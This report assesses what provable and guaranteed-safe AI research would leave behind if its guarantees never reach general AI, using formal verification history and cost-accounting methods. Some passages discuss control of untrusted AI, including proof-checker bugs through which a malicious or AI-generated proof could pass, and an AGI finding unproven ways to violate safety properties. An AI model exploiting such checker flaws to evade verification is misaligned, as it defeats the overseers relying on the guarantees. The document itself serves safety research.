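# The value of provable AI safety research if guarantees never reach general AI

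## Provable AI safety and the claim that it pays off even if it falls short

Researchers in provable AI safety try to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. Their main tool is formal verification, which uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system satisfies a stated property in every case allowed by a mathematical model of that system. Chip designers have used it routinely for more than twenty years. The most ambitious goal is to extend such guarantees to general-purpose AI acting in the open world, an outcome called full scaling in this report. Nobody has achieved it, and researchers disagree about whether anybody will.

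If guarantees never reach general AI, the research would still leave behind things such as verified software, precise specifications and people who know how to write both. Some of the field's leading advocates have argued that these would be worth having anyway. The research's value in that case is its residual value, which a funder or young researcher has to weigh against other uses of the same money and years, mainly interpretability, scalable oversight and AI governance. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways people can judge AI work that is too long or difficult to check alone, often with help from other AI systems. AI governance work deals with the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that govern how companies and states build and use AI.

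### Specifications, proofs and proof checkers

Testing a program checks only some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. A proof needs a formal specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. Some specifications are easy to write. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a computer that nobody can get into without valid credentials. Others are very hard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

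Researchers write machine-checkable proofs in a proof assistant, a program in which a person (or, increasingly, a language model) states a theorem and builds the argument in a formal language. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, includes many automated procedures, called tactics, that search for proof steps. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's internals, explains that a tactic only has to produce a finished proof in a minimal language, which a small separate program called the kernel then checks. Users therefore don't need to trust the tactics. Checking a proof takes little effort, even when finding it is extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for another system, Metamath, that is 300 lines of Python.

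A very clever and possibly hostile machine can search for the proof, and people only have to trust the checker. This is a large part of the method's appeal to AI safety researchers.

A proof still depends on its trusted computing base, the hardware, software and assumptions that must be correct for the proof to mean anything in practice. This includes the kernel for a theorem in Lean, and also the compiler for a program that is proved correct in Lean and then compiled. In July 2026 the Lean project fixed two kernel bugs within a week of each other. A malicious program could have used either one to make the kernel accept a proof of a falsehood, from which any theorem follows. Lean's release notes (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding the earlier bug with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. In September *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security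 firm Trail of Bits, showed a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a routine for cutting up strings of text.

Lean's developers (2026) encourage outsiders to write rival kernels, because two kernels that disagree about a proof reveal a mistake in at least one of them. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the second July bug. But according to Lean's notes on that release (2026), Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. An honest mathematician would be very unlikely to write such a proof by accident. However, the Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", alongside deliberate attacks, and provable AI safety would have to rely on proofs from an AI that nobody trusts.

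The manual also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, which no kernel can settle. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, which bumbledraven (2026) shared on Hacker News in April 2026, describes such a case. The verified code itself was fine, but there were two bugs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and arose because nobody had thought to specify the relevant property. The other was a memory error in the Lean runtime underneath.

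### Guaranteed safe AI, worked on a water tank

The best-known programme in the area is guaranteed safe AI, or GS AI, which Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors named and defined in a 2024 paper. David Dalrymple was at ARIA, a British public research funder that set up its own programme around the idea. The paper defines a GS AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts. A world model describes the system's surroundings mathematically, so that one can work out what each action could lead to. A safety specification picks out which of those outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the AI system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a proof that a violation is impossible in the model, but the definition also allows an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such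 a bound that gets more reliable with more computing.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The example predates the GS AI label by seven years but has all three parts of GS AI. A tank holds up to 100 litres of hot water. A program opens and closes the inflow valve and learns by trial and error to keep the heating bill down.

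The world model gives only a range for each flow, not its exact value at any moment. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and while it is closed, none flows in. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second whether the valve is open or closed.

The specification is that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and that the valve, once switched, must keep its new setting for three seconds to limit wear. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, most of this reads:

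$$G(\text{level} > 0) \;\land\; G(\text{level} < 100) \;\land\; G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second. The last clause requires a newly closed valve to stay shut for two more seconds, and a matching clause, omitted above, requires a newly opened valve to stay open for just as long.

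For the verifier, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the flows, always within the stated ranges and always as unhelpfully as possible. An algorithm finds every situation from which some way of working the valve keeps the specification intact whatever the opponent does. Out of this comes a small program, which they call a shield, that sits between the learner and the valve and blocks any action leading out of those situations. (They proved the construction correct on paper, without a proof assistant.)

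The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case 2 litres a second come in and nothing goes out, so the level rises by 6 litres. From 93 litres it would reach 99, the highest whole number of litres allowed. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 4 litres for closing the valve, because the tank may lose 3 litres before the valve can open again, leaving 1.

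The guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it would hold even if the learner were an enormous neural network that nobody understands. GS AI borrows this feature, which is why its proponents don't consider the opacity of modern AI fatal to their plan. People are still developing shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that automatically generates the world model and the shield for small grid worlds, including one where an agent on slippery ground has to avoid lava.

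The tank's world model is crude, but that is acceptable as long as it is sound, meaning that its ranges include everything the real tank does. A model with an inflow of exactly 1.5 litres a second would be precise but unsound, because the real inflow can differ. (Likewise, a sound proof checker never accepts a proof of something false.) *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) makes the distinction between soundness and precision central to its defence of the approach. A model on which the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact, and the guarantee depends on accuracy.

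But more cautious assumptions can make a shield more restrictive or even impossible. If the engineers could only be sure that the inflow stays between 1 and 5 litres a second, three seconds could add 15 litres, and the shield would have to block opening the valve above 84 litres. If they could not rule out an inflow of zero with the valve open, no shield would exist, because the opponent could drain the tank whatever the valve did. A model can be so cautious that nothing useful follows from it, and much of the disagreement about GS AI is over how often that would happen outside toy examples.

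Now suppose a plumber fits a wider supply pipe and 3 litres a second come in. The valve opens when the tank holds 93 litres, another nine arrive, and the tank overflows. The theorems are still true, but Alshiekh and colleagues proved them about a program and a mathematical tank, which the real tank no longer matches. Their construction makes this explicit by counting any run of the game in which the tank departs from its model as a win for the shield. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, makes the same point about the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee about the physical landing.

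Proponents of GS AI accept this. Ammann proposes monitoring the system while it runs and handing over to a more conservative controller when the data stop fitting the model. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, a one-in-a-million chance per second that the flow leaves its range would lower the guarantee to about 92 per cent over a day. Although the proof gives certainty about the program, the figure for the real tank can be no more reliable than the evidence about the pipes.

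### Where the fallback claim comes from

The idea that provable AI safety research is useful even if it falls short comes from its own proponents. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the GS AI approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. They wait until the discussion near the end to call "quick partial successes" plausible and useful. Their examples are provably compliant cybersecurity, geofencing (hardware that works only in permitted places), remote kill switches, and verified sensors and actuators. They write that these may be feasible even if the most ambitious proposals are not, and "would still provide benefits in their own right".

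The same passage argues for an "anytime" portfolio of research, because nobody knows when AI systems will reach each level of dangerous capability. The portfolio would run from cheap methods, such as testing and red-teaming (hiring people to attack the system), to expensive ones, such as proof. Computer scientists call an algorithm "anytime" if it has a usable answer ready whenever somebody stops it. The portfolio should likewise give society the best safeguards available when the danger arrives.

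The portfolio argument and the fallback claim are often made together, but a funder should distinguish them. A portfolio can justify a long shot that yields nothing if it fails, much as an investor holds shares in start-ups even though most will fail. The fallback claim is that provable safety research has value even if its guarantees never reach general AI. If that residual value turned out to be zero, the fallback claim would be false, but the portfolio argument could still hold if there were a small chance that the guarantees would scale fully.

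Ammann, who co-wrote the paper but replied to critics in her own name, gives the fallback more weight. She writes that GS AI approaches stand to produce significant value for society even short of full-scale solutions, chiefly by securing critical infrastructure, and she repeats the call for an "anytime" portfolio. She thinks the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but she doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots. Much of her case would therefore hold even if guarantees never reach general AI, though not all of it, because she also hopes to use GS AI to contain systems too dangerous for people to deal with directly.

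This evidence is thin. Both texts are by advocates and describe mostly future benefits, and neither quantifies them or compares them with what the same money would buy elsewhere. The texts do show that serious people in the field make the claim, and roughly what they mean by it.

Tegmark and Omohundro had taken a much stronger position in 2023. The subtitle of their paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models has a proof. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and that a powerful enough AGI may well find it. (This reasoning applies to the system as formally described, so the plumber example is relevant here too.) They also expect nearer-term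 gains in cybersecurity, privacy and critical infrastructure to improve safety immediately, but they present these as steps towards AGI that carries its own proof of safety. Somebody who accepts their argument has little use for a fallback, since people could still lose control of an unproven AGI even if power grids were well secured. Both men were nevertheless among the core authors on the 2024 paper, which includes the fallback.

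## Defining failure and counting what survives it

The research's remaining value depends on why the guarantees never reached general AI. A verified operating-system kernel is as useful as before if the reason is that nobody can define harm, but it may have come too late if the reason is that the tools arrived ten years late. Assigning a single value to the research for every kind of failure would miss this difference.

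### Five ways to fall short

World models of open environments might never be good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model will often have to cover human behaviour, and that an interpretable and highly accurate model of a person would itself be an AGI. Their workaround is to allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and have the verifier check all of them. That can keep the model sound, but a model that allows too many behaviours can rule out every useful action, as with the water tank. *AI and World Models* (2026) also requires the model to cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. Evidence that anyone can do this is scarce. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, found much less direct evidence on the safety of world models than on safety in neighbouring fields such as robotics, and warned against generalising from simulations to unrestricted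 operation.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case good enough models of the world must be possible. That may be true, but the only such model might be inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit.

Another possibility is that nobody manages to specify harm. Engineers can substitute a measurable proxy, but one that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Handwritten rules for limited properties, which designers of automatic controllers write routinely, are at level 3. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that failing to specify a single critical rule is enough to undermine the whole effort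 to guarantee safety. Even if that is right, narrow rules remain usable. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, describes a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, which doesn't require a mathematical definition of harm.

Proofs might also stay intractable for large learned systems. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify a general AI infallibly, completely and tractably. He relies partly on Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. His argument does only limited damage to GS AI, because developers only need to certify programs they designed with a proof in mind. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could verify one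 fixed system at one moment, and he thinks narrow systems that have stopped changing remain certifiable. But he denies that an algorithm could tell in advance whether a guarantee would survive a system's next change to itself. GS AI can also check a model's outputs instead of its inner workings, so this failure would require that outputs such as long plans or large programs be intractable to verify too.

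Ammann expects AI assistants to do much of the work of writing models and specifications, with people auditing the results. But good enough assistants might not appear until the dangerous systems she hopes to contain are already in use. Tegmark and Omohundro conceded in 2023 that an AI might need AGI-level intelligence to turn its own black-box knowledge into code.

Another possible failure is that the tools work but AI developers don't use them. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about the "safety tax", the extra cost that tempts a developer to skip a safety measure. They hope developers would pay most of it only once, because specifications and verification methods carry over from one AI system to the next. But a system that acts only on verified outputs can't do work that nobody can verify. One commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work such a system could still do.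 If that fraction is small, a competitor selling unrestricted AI would probably take the market.

Several of these obstacles could occur together. To keep the probabilities from adding up to more than one, an appraiser can count each possible future only under the obstacle that does most to prevent full scaling, or give a common combination its own entry.

### What each failure spares

The table marks which byproducts would survive each failure. The entries are judgements based on what each byproduct needs to exist and find a user. One byproduct, the safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some of the claims in it can be theorems.

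| Byproduct | World models too poor | Harm can't be specified | Proofs intractable | Tools too late | Developers don't adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified components | Yes: they need a model of a program, not of society | Yes: "no memory errors" is easy to state | Mostly: small programs stay provable | Early ones only | Partly: other industries can use them |
| Hardened infrastructure | Partly: software yes, physical plant only where well understood | Yes: operators already have numerical limits | Partly: simple controllers yes, large learned ones no | Only what operators installed in time | Mostly: the choice belongs to operators |
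| Specifications | Partly: those about inputs and outputs | Partly: narrow rules only | Yes: they can still guide tests and monitors | Early ones only | Partly: regulators and auditors can use them |
| Proven claims in safety cases | Partly: claims about code, not consequences | Partly: narrow claims only | Partly: claims about small parts | Early ones only | Mostly no: developers write the safety cases |
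| Scientific models | Partly: well-understood fields only | Yes: a model can describe without judging harm | Yes: scientists can simulate without proofs | Partly: the science keeps its use | Yes: scientists are the users |
| Trained people | Yes: they can work on software | Yes: they can work on narrow rules | Mostly: some skills lose their use | Partly: if they had time to change field | Yes: they can work elsewhere |

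Many of the entries are "partly" because parts of a guarantee can hold even when the whole fails. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives a formal version of this for agents that pursue many goals. A few hard goals are enough to make a guarantee vacuous if it has to cover every goal, but the paper's procedure can still identify the parts of the world where the agent's implied model is accurate.

Lateness does the most widespread damage, but a component finished this year protects whatever runs on it from now on, even if the programme that paid for it misses its deadline. A component due at the end of the programme would be late too. Someone who mainly fears lateness should therefore prefer projects that deliver something usable early. There is much less reason to hurry if the main fear is that harm can't be specified.

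This kind of table has a precedent. In 2001 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed two decades of energy research funded by the Department of Energy. Its *Framework for the Study* sorts results by whether the technology worked and whether economic and policy conditions favoured it. A finished technology counts as a realised benefit if conditions favour it, and as an option if they might do so later. Everything else, including whatever a failed programme leaves behind, counts as knowledge. Under that scheme, working safety tools that developers ignore would be an option, because a new law or a bad accident could change developers' minds. But residual value assumes that guarantees never reach general AI, so the only option it includes is using the tools on narrower systems.

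The review covered $22.3 billion of spending and judged it worthwhile, especially when options and knowledge were counted as benefits, according to Physics Today's *energy research report*. But much of the case rested on successful research, such as the work on energy efficiency, which cost about $7 billion and saved about $30 billion. The review is therefore a precedent for counting what failed research leaves behind, but weak evidence that those benefits alone would cover a programme's cost.

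### The accounting formula

The National Academies' *Overall Findings and Recommendations*, from the same review, criticised the department for having no consistent method of estimating benefits. Funders of AI safety face the same difficulty when they compare proofs with interpretability or governance. One formula that separates the questions is

$$E = p\,V + \sum_f P(f) \sum_i q(i\mid f)\; v(i)\; c(i) \;-\; h$$

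E is the expected value of the research before subtracting its cost, p is the chance of full scaling, and V is the value of full scaling. The formula has no separate counterfactual term, so the appraiser must first subtract from V any value that would have arisen without the funding, which leaves little of V for one grant among hundreds.

Here f indexes the failures and P(f) is the chance of each one, so p and all the P(f) add up to one. The byproducts are indexed by i. For each byproduct, q(i|f) is the chance that the research delivers it given failure f, v(i) is its value if delivered, and c(i) is its counterfactual share, the part of that value that would not exist without the grant. A "yes" in the table means only that the failure itself does not lower q. The project can still fail to deliver the byproduct for ordinary reasons.

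The term h is the harm the research does. For example, operators might trust a guarantee more than its world model justifies. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose training an AI to formalise the mathematical and computer science literature and prove its results. They argue that this AI would know little about the outside world, but other developers could use the same training methods to make general systems more capable.

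The formula gives the residual value when p is set to zero and the P(f) are scaled up to add to one. It simplifies by giving each byproduct the same value under every failure, but a hardened power grid is presumably worth more in a world where powerful AI is running without guarantees than in one where developers never built it.

The main methods for this count come from ordinary evaluation of public research. The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) weights outcomes by probability, separates technical success from market acceptance, and credits a programme only with the difference it makes. In an example with invented numbers, government funding for a lighting programme raises the chance that American industry reaches 150 lumens per watt from zero to 10 per cent, and the chance that it reaches 100 from 30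 to 50 per cent. The expected benefit is $3,136 million with the programme and $2,323 million without it. The report therefore credits the programme with the difference of $813 million, about a quarter of the $3,136 million.

The council also used three scenarios for energy prices and carbon limits, and discouraged reviewers from averaging the results into one number. Valuing the byproducts separately under each failure would help here too, because readers who disagree about the probabilities P(f) could then apply their own.

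Estimates of v(i) for security work are unlikely to be precise, because the work is valuable mainly for making rare disasters less likely or less severe. Even for air pollution, which researchers had studied for decades, the National Research Council found that the highest published estimates of damage per ton were 6 to 1,000 times the lowest, depending on the pollutant.

### Three counting rules and a firewall

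In a hypothetical case, a power company installs a firewall that has been proved correct and will use it for ten years. It prevents £10 million more damage a year than the company's old one. The research team claims this £100 million benefit twice, once under "verified components" and again under "hardened infrastructure".

The count should include only benefits that would not have happened anyway. The verified firewall should therefore be compared with the best proven alternative a buyer could have chosen, even if few people used it yet, rather than with the old firewall. The National Academies' committee compared each technology this way. Suppose an unverified firewall already on sale would prevent £6 million of the yearly damage, and a private firm would have released an equally good verified one after five years. The grant then adds £4 million a year for five years, or £20 million, which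 makes the counterfactual share 0.2.

**Each artefact should be counted once.** The firewall prevents the same £20 million of damage whichever heading it appears under. That benefit belongs under infrastructure, where the protection happens. Value should be added under components only if the firewall has a further use, such as another team building its code into a data centre. The committee treated knowledge the same way, counting only what had value beyond the benefits it had already listed.

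**A byproduct is worth less if it arrives after it is needed.** If attacks on power companies start now and the firewall is two years late, the grant adds three years of protection, worth £12 million, because the private firm's product still appears after five years. The delay is a fifth of the ten-year period, but it removes two-fifths of the value the grant adds. If one attack in the first year were going to do nearly all the damage, the late firewall would be worth almost nothing. In the formula, a delay that loses part of a byproduct's value lowers v(i), and a byproduct that arrives too late to serve its purpose at all counts as undelivered.

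The claim has gone from £200 million to £12 million, though the firewall works exactly as its makers promised.

### Average projects and changing yardsticks

An appraiser who follows all three rules can still value the wrong project, because a field's record shows the average return on past projects, while a funder needs to estimate the return on the next one. The energy efficiency programmes returned more than four dollars for each dollar spent, but the National Research Council described large commercial successes, such as better refrigerator compressors, alongside costly failures that produced no commercial technology. Extra funding in 2001 could not have produced the gains from the compressor a second time. Likewise, a famous verified kernel is weak evidence of what the next verification grant would produce, particularly if earlier funders have already taken the best projects.

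Another mistake is to switch between safety value and general economic value mid-argument. A critic who attended the workshop behind the 2024 paper made a related complaint in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The critic said that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that GS AI is feasible, but current or near-future AI when explaining why it matters, though the critic granted that these are often different advocates. In the same thread, someone remarked that fixing software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda". Others replied that AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so computer security is part of AI safety.

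Both sides have a point, and stating what v(i) measures, then keeping to that, settles the matter for a given grant. If it measures reduced risk from AI, the firewall counts to the extent that it stops AI-run attacks or protects AI models from theft. If it measures all benefits to society, the £12 million counts in full, but so must the side benefits of rival grants. The 2001 committee usually excluded gains unrelated to a programme's aims because the same money might have produced side benefits elsewhere too.

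Funders also tend to be responsible for only a small share of any general economic value, since most of it would have arisen without them. The National Research Council observed that the government may have no reason to take part in a programme that can be justified on economic grounds alone. If a verified product saves its buyers a lot of money, a company would probably have built it anyway, so a philanthropist who pays for it may only be bringing it forward by a few years.

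## What earlier formal verification programmes left behind

Researchers in formal verification spent decades trying to make proving ordinary software correct a routine part of programming, and they didn't succeed. The theories and tools they left behind are the closest thing funders have to a base rate for what research like this is worth when it misses its main goal.

### The verifying compiler

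A compiler turns source code into instructions that a machine can run. A verifying compiler would also prove, before the program ran, that it met its specification. The idea emerged in the 1960s, but researchers gave up on it in the 1970s, partly because the computers of the time could not support the proofs. In *The Verifying Compiler* (2003), Tony Hoare proposed reviving it as a "grand challenge" for the whole field, the kind of project that might take a thousand person-years over a decade or more.

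One of Hoare's seventeen criteria for a good grand challenge was that the work should bring some benefit "even if the project as a whole fails". Dalrymple and colleagues made much the same claim for guaranteed safe AI twenty-one years later. Hoare's version can now be checked against the record.

He would count the verifying compiler a success if it became a standard tool in some widely used programming toolset and researchers had tested it on millions of lines of open-source code, removing thousands of errors. He hoped that, in the longer run, ordinary commercial software would have an 80 per cent chance of needing no correction in its first ten years.

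*The Verified Software Initiative* (Hoare, Misra and colleagues, 2007) set out a fifteen-year plan to produce a comprehensive theory of programming, a coherent set of tools that could handle industrial software, and a collection of verified programs fit to replace unverified ones already in service. In September 2022, the year the plan was due to end, *The Verified Software Programme* (Shankar, 2022) reported on a six-week research programme in the same field. Shankar, who had co-written the 2007 plan, described the research programme as laying the foundation for a rigorous science of specifying and building software. Researchers from Microsoft and Amazon had given talks, so industry was still interested, but the plan had called for much more than foundations by then.

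Researchers finished some impressive verified programs, including the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, but almost all software in use remains unverified. Many good tools exist, but they do not form a single coherent set. Hoare and colleagues had named this as their main scientific risk, because experience with verifying one program might not carry over to the next.

The results on Hoare's own test are also mixed. Tools have removed far more than thousands of errors, but mostly without proving any program correct. The compiler for Rust, first released in a stable version in 2015, is a limited kind of verifying compiler because it rules out most memory errors in ordinary code. Software still doesn't generally go ten years without needing correction, and many phones install security updates every month.

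### Five byproducts that people used

**Hardware verification.** In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions slightly wrong, because five entries were missing from the table it used to look up intermediate digits. Intel took a charge of $475 million, mostly to replace chips, and then greatly expanded its use of proof on arithmetic circuits. Proof suits circuits because they have finitely many states. In 1986 Randal Bryant had published a compact way to represent true-or-false functions, the binary decision diagram, which lets a program compare a circuit with its specification on all inputs at once. Diagrams of multipliers and dividers get too big, so engineers split those proofs into parts and join them with a theorem prover. By the time of the Core i7 chip in 2008, proof had largely replaced conventional testing of the arithmetic unit.

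**Abstract interpretation.** Patrick and Radhia Cousot published this theory in 1977. An analyser based on it tracks a range for each variable instead of an exact value. If x lies between 0 and 10, then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 21, so a program can safely use 2x + 1 to pick an entry from a list numbered 0 to 21. If the ranges are too wide, the analyser raises false alarms. In 2001 a team at the École normale supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée, an analyser tuned to the style of code in Airbus's flight-control systems. In 2003 Astrée proved that 132,000 lines of the A340's flight-control software could not cause a run-time error, such as dividing by zero. Of the five byproducts, abstract interpretation comes closest to Hoare's ideal, although the A340 proof doesn't establish that the aircraft responds correctly to its pilot.

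**Software model checking.** *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) reports that device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware such as printers and graphics cards, caused 85 per cent of Windows XP's crashes. Microsoft researchers had started the SLAM project in 2000 to check whether drivers obeyed the rules for calling Windows, such as not releasing a lock they hadn't acquired.

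SLAM replaces the driver with a simpler program that has the same branches and loops but only true-or-false variables, then explores everything that program could do. Suppose a driver acquires a lock if x > 0 and later releases it if x > 0. The simpler program at first ignores x, so SLAM finds a path that releases the lock without acquiring it. SLAM checks this path against the real code, finds that no value of x permits it, adds a variable for "x > 0" and tries again. The second attempt proves that the driver obeys the locking rule. This process may never finish, but *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011) reports that SLAM gives a definite answer over 96 per cent of the time on large classes of drivers.

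Microsoft built SLAM into a tool called Static Driver Verifier. During the development of Windows 7, its engineers ran the tool after all their others, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. This is better evidence than most bug counts because the other tools had already missed those bugs, though later testing might have caught some. But the benefit that mattered most is unknown, because Microsoft had no reliable data on the bugs the tool found in drivers from outside companies. In *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*, Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) considered those drivers the most important for the stability of Windows.

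**Separation logic.** Programs that pass around references to memory are hard to reason about because a change in one place can affect code that seems unrelated. Separation logic, which dates from 2001, lets a person or program reason about only the memory that a procedure touches. *Infer*, an Imperial College London case study of the university's research, describes what followed. The first semi-automated tool appeared in 2005, but its users had to annotate every procedure by hand. In 2009 Cristiano Calcagno, Dino Distefano and colleagues published a method for automatically working out what each procedure needs from memory to run safely. An analyser could now check a huge program one procedure at a time and, after an edit, recheck only the affected procedures. Calcagno and Distefano founded a company that year to sell a tool called Infer, and Facebook (now Meta) bought the company's assets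 in 2013 for an undisclosed sum.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that Facebook's developers had fixed over 100,000 issues flagged by Infer. Much of that depended on when developers saw the reports. At first the team ran Infer overnight and assigned the resulting bugs to developers, who fixed almost none of them. When Infer instead commented on new code while colleagues were reviewing it, developers fixed over 70 per cent, even though the analysis and the rate of false alarms were the same.

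**SMT solvers.** An SMT solver takes a logical formula about things like numbers and strings of text, and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories.) Amazon's cloud customers write policies that control who can read their data, and these get confusing when one rule allows what another forbids. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, presented a tool called Zelkova in 2018 that translates policies into formulas. To check for leaks, it can ask a solver whether any request r satisfies

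$$\text{allowed}(r) \land \lnot\,\text{insider}(r)$$

A solution is an outsider's request that the policy would allow. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the policy keeps out every outsider. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports about a billion calls a day to a single solver, cvc5, across Zelkova's successors and other Amazon products. That is very heavy use for a research tool, but a funder can't tell from that figure how many leaks the checks prevented, or how many of those a simpler checker would have caught.

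### How long each one took

The answer depends heavily on when we start counting. The table gives two starting points for each tool, the founding idea and a later idea that the tool also needed. Choosing these starting points takes some judgement.

| Tool | Founding idea | Later idea it needed | In serious use | Lag from founding idea | Lag from later idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's arithmetic proofs | Model checking, 1981 | Binary decision diagrams, 1986 | Late 1990s | More than 15 years | More than 10 years |
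| Astrée | Abstract interpretation, 1977 | Ranges and other abstractions tuned to flight code, from 2001 | 2003 | 26 years | About 2 years |
| Static Driver Verifier | Model checking, 1981 | Automatic abstraction to true-or-false variables, 1997 | By 2004, inside Microsoft | About 23 years | About 7 years |
| Infer | Separation logic, 2001 | Working out each procedure's needs, 2009 | 2013 | 12 years | 4 years |
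| Zelkova | Combining solvers for different theories, 1979 | Practical solvers for text, about 2014 | By 2018 | About 39 years | About 4 years |

The results of grants for new theory have typically taken one to four decades to reach users, while the results of grants for the last piece needed for practical use have often taken less than a decade. These figures cover only ideas that eventually reached users.

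### The programmes nobody celebrates

Most of this evidence comes from people who built or paid for the tools. Imperial College London wrote its case study for a national assessment of British universities, so it had good reason to present the results favourably. Imperial reports that Uber used Infer among several tools in an effort that cut one type of crash tenfold, but the article it cites is about NullAway, a different tool that Uber built itself. A funder who credited Infer with the whole reduction would break the counterfactual rule, and one who credited both tools in full would count the reduction twice.

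Failures are harder to find, since few people write ten-year retrospectives of failed projects. One from the 1980s is Digital Equipment Corporation's secure kernel for its VAX computers. The company spent most of the decade on it, aiming for the US government's highest security rating, which required a formally verified design. It cancelled the product in 1990, before it went on general sale. The kernel worked well enough, but too few customers wanted it. The project was a failure of adoption (see the earlier table of failures), and it left some useful papers and experienced engineers but no protected computers.

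Even a successful verification tool can be retired. Microsoft told driver developers in its *SDV Deprecation Announcement* that it was retiring Static Driver Verifier and leaving it out of the development kit for Windows 24H2. The replacement, CodeQL, lets developers query code as if it were a database, but it cannot read the old tool's rules. Microsoft's engineers had written more than 470 of those rules by 2011. They planned to rewrite some for CodeQL, so part of the old tool's value may survive as specifications without the proof engine. But a funder who assumed that a verified component or its tools would stay useful indefinitely would have been wrong here after about twenty years.

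It is hard to tell whether a research programme was a dead end. In 1980, the original attempt at a verifying compiler would have looked like a failure that had produced little, yet Hoare's 2003 revival and several of the tools above drew on the same ideas. An appraisal made ten years after a programme ends can miss most of its value. It can also be right, and nobody can tell which by looking only at programmes whose ideas survived.

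Calculating a base rate would require a list of all funded verification programmes and their costs, including the programmes that left nothing. Five successes out of an unknown number show that byproducts can be large, but not how likely the next programme is to produce one. The costs are nearly as obscure. Facebook didn't disclose what it paid for Infer, and even a known price would leave out the years of publicly funded research behind it.

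Some of the field's optimism comes from comparing modest costs with enormous damage. Hoare cited an estimate that unreliable software cost the United States $60 billion a year. If a person-year cost $200,000, his thousand person-years would cost $200 million, and cutting the damage by a third of one per cent for one year would repay that. Almost any plausible success would repay its cost on these terms, but so would almost any plausible rival, such as better testing. The comparison also assumes that the research delivers something.

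### Whether the byproducts needed the grand aim

Hoare's 2003 challenge to build a verifying compiler deserves little credit for Intel's proofs, SLAM, Astrée, separation logic or SMT solving, which all began before he issued it. He even cited recent progress in model checking and in solvers as reasons to think that such a compiler had become feasible.

The Verified Software Initiative has a similar problem. In 2007 Hoare and colleagues expected industry to pursue research with quick payoffs, such as floating-point arithmetic and device drivers, while their own project addressed the fundamental questions. Intel and Microsoft succeeded in those two areas, so Hoare and colleagues had in effect left two of the best byproducts to industry.

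The older ambition of proving whole programs correct has a better claim to credit for later tools. Separation logic extends a logic that Hoare published in 1969 for proving programs correct, and a company working to a deadline probably wouldn't have invented it to find crashes in a phone app. Ball and colleagues likewise credit decades of earlier research for SLAM's success. They also report that full correctness remained largely out of reach, so many researchers turned to checking particular properties they could specify.

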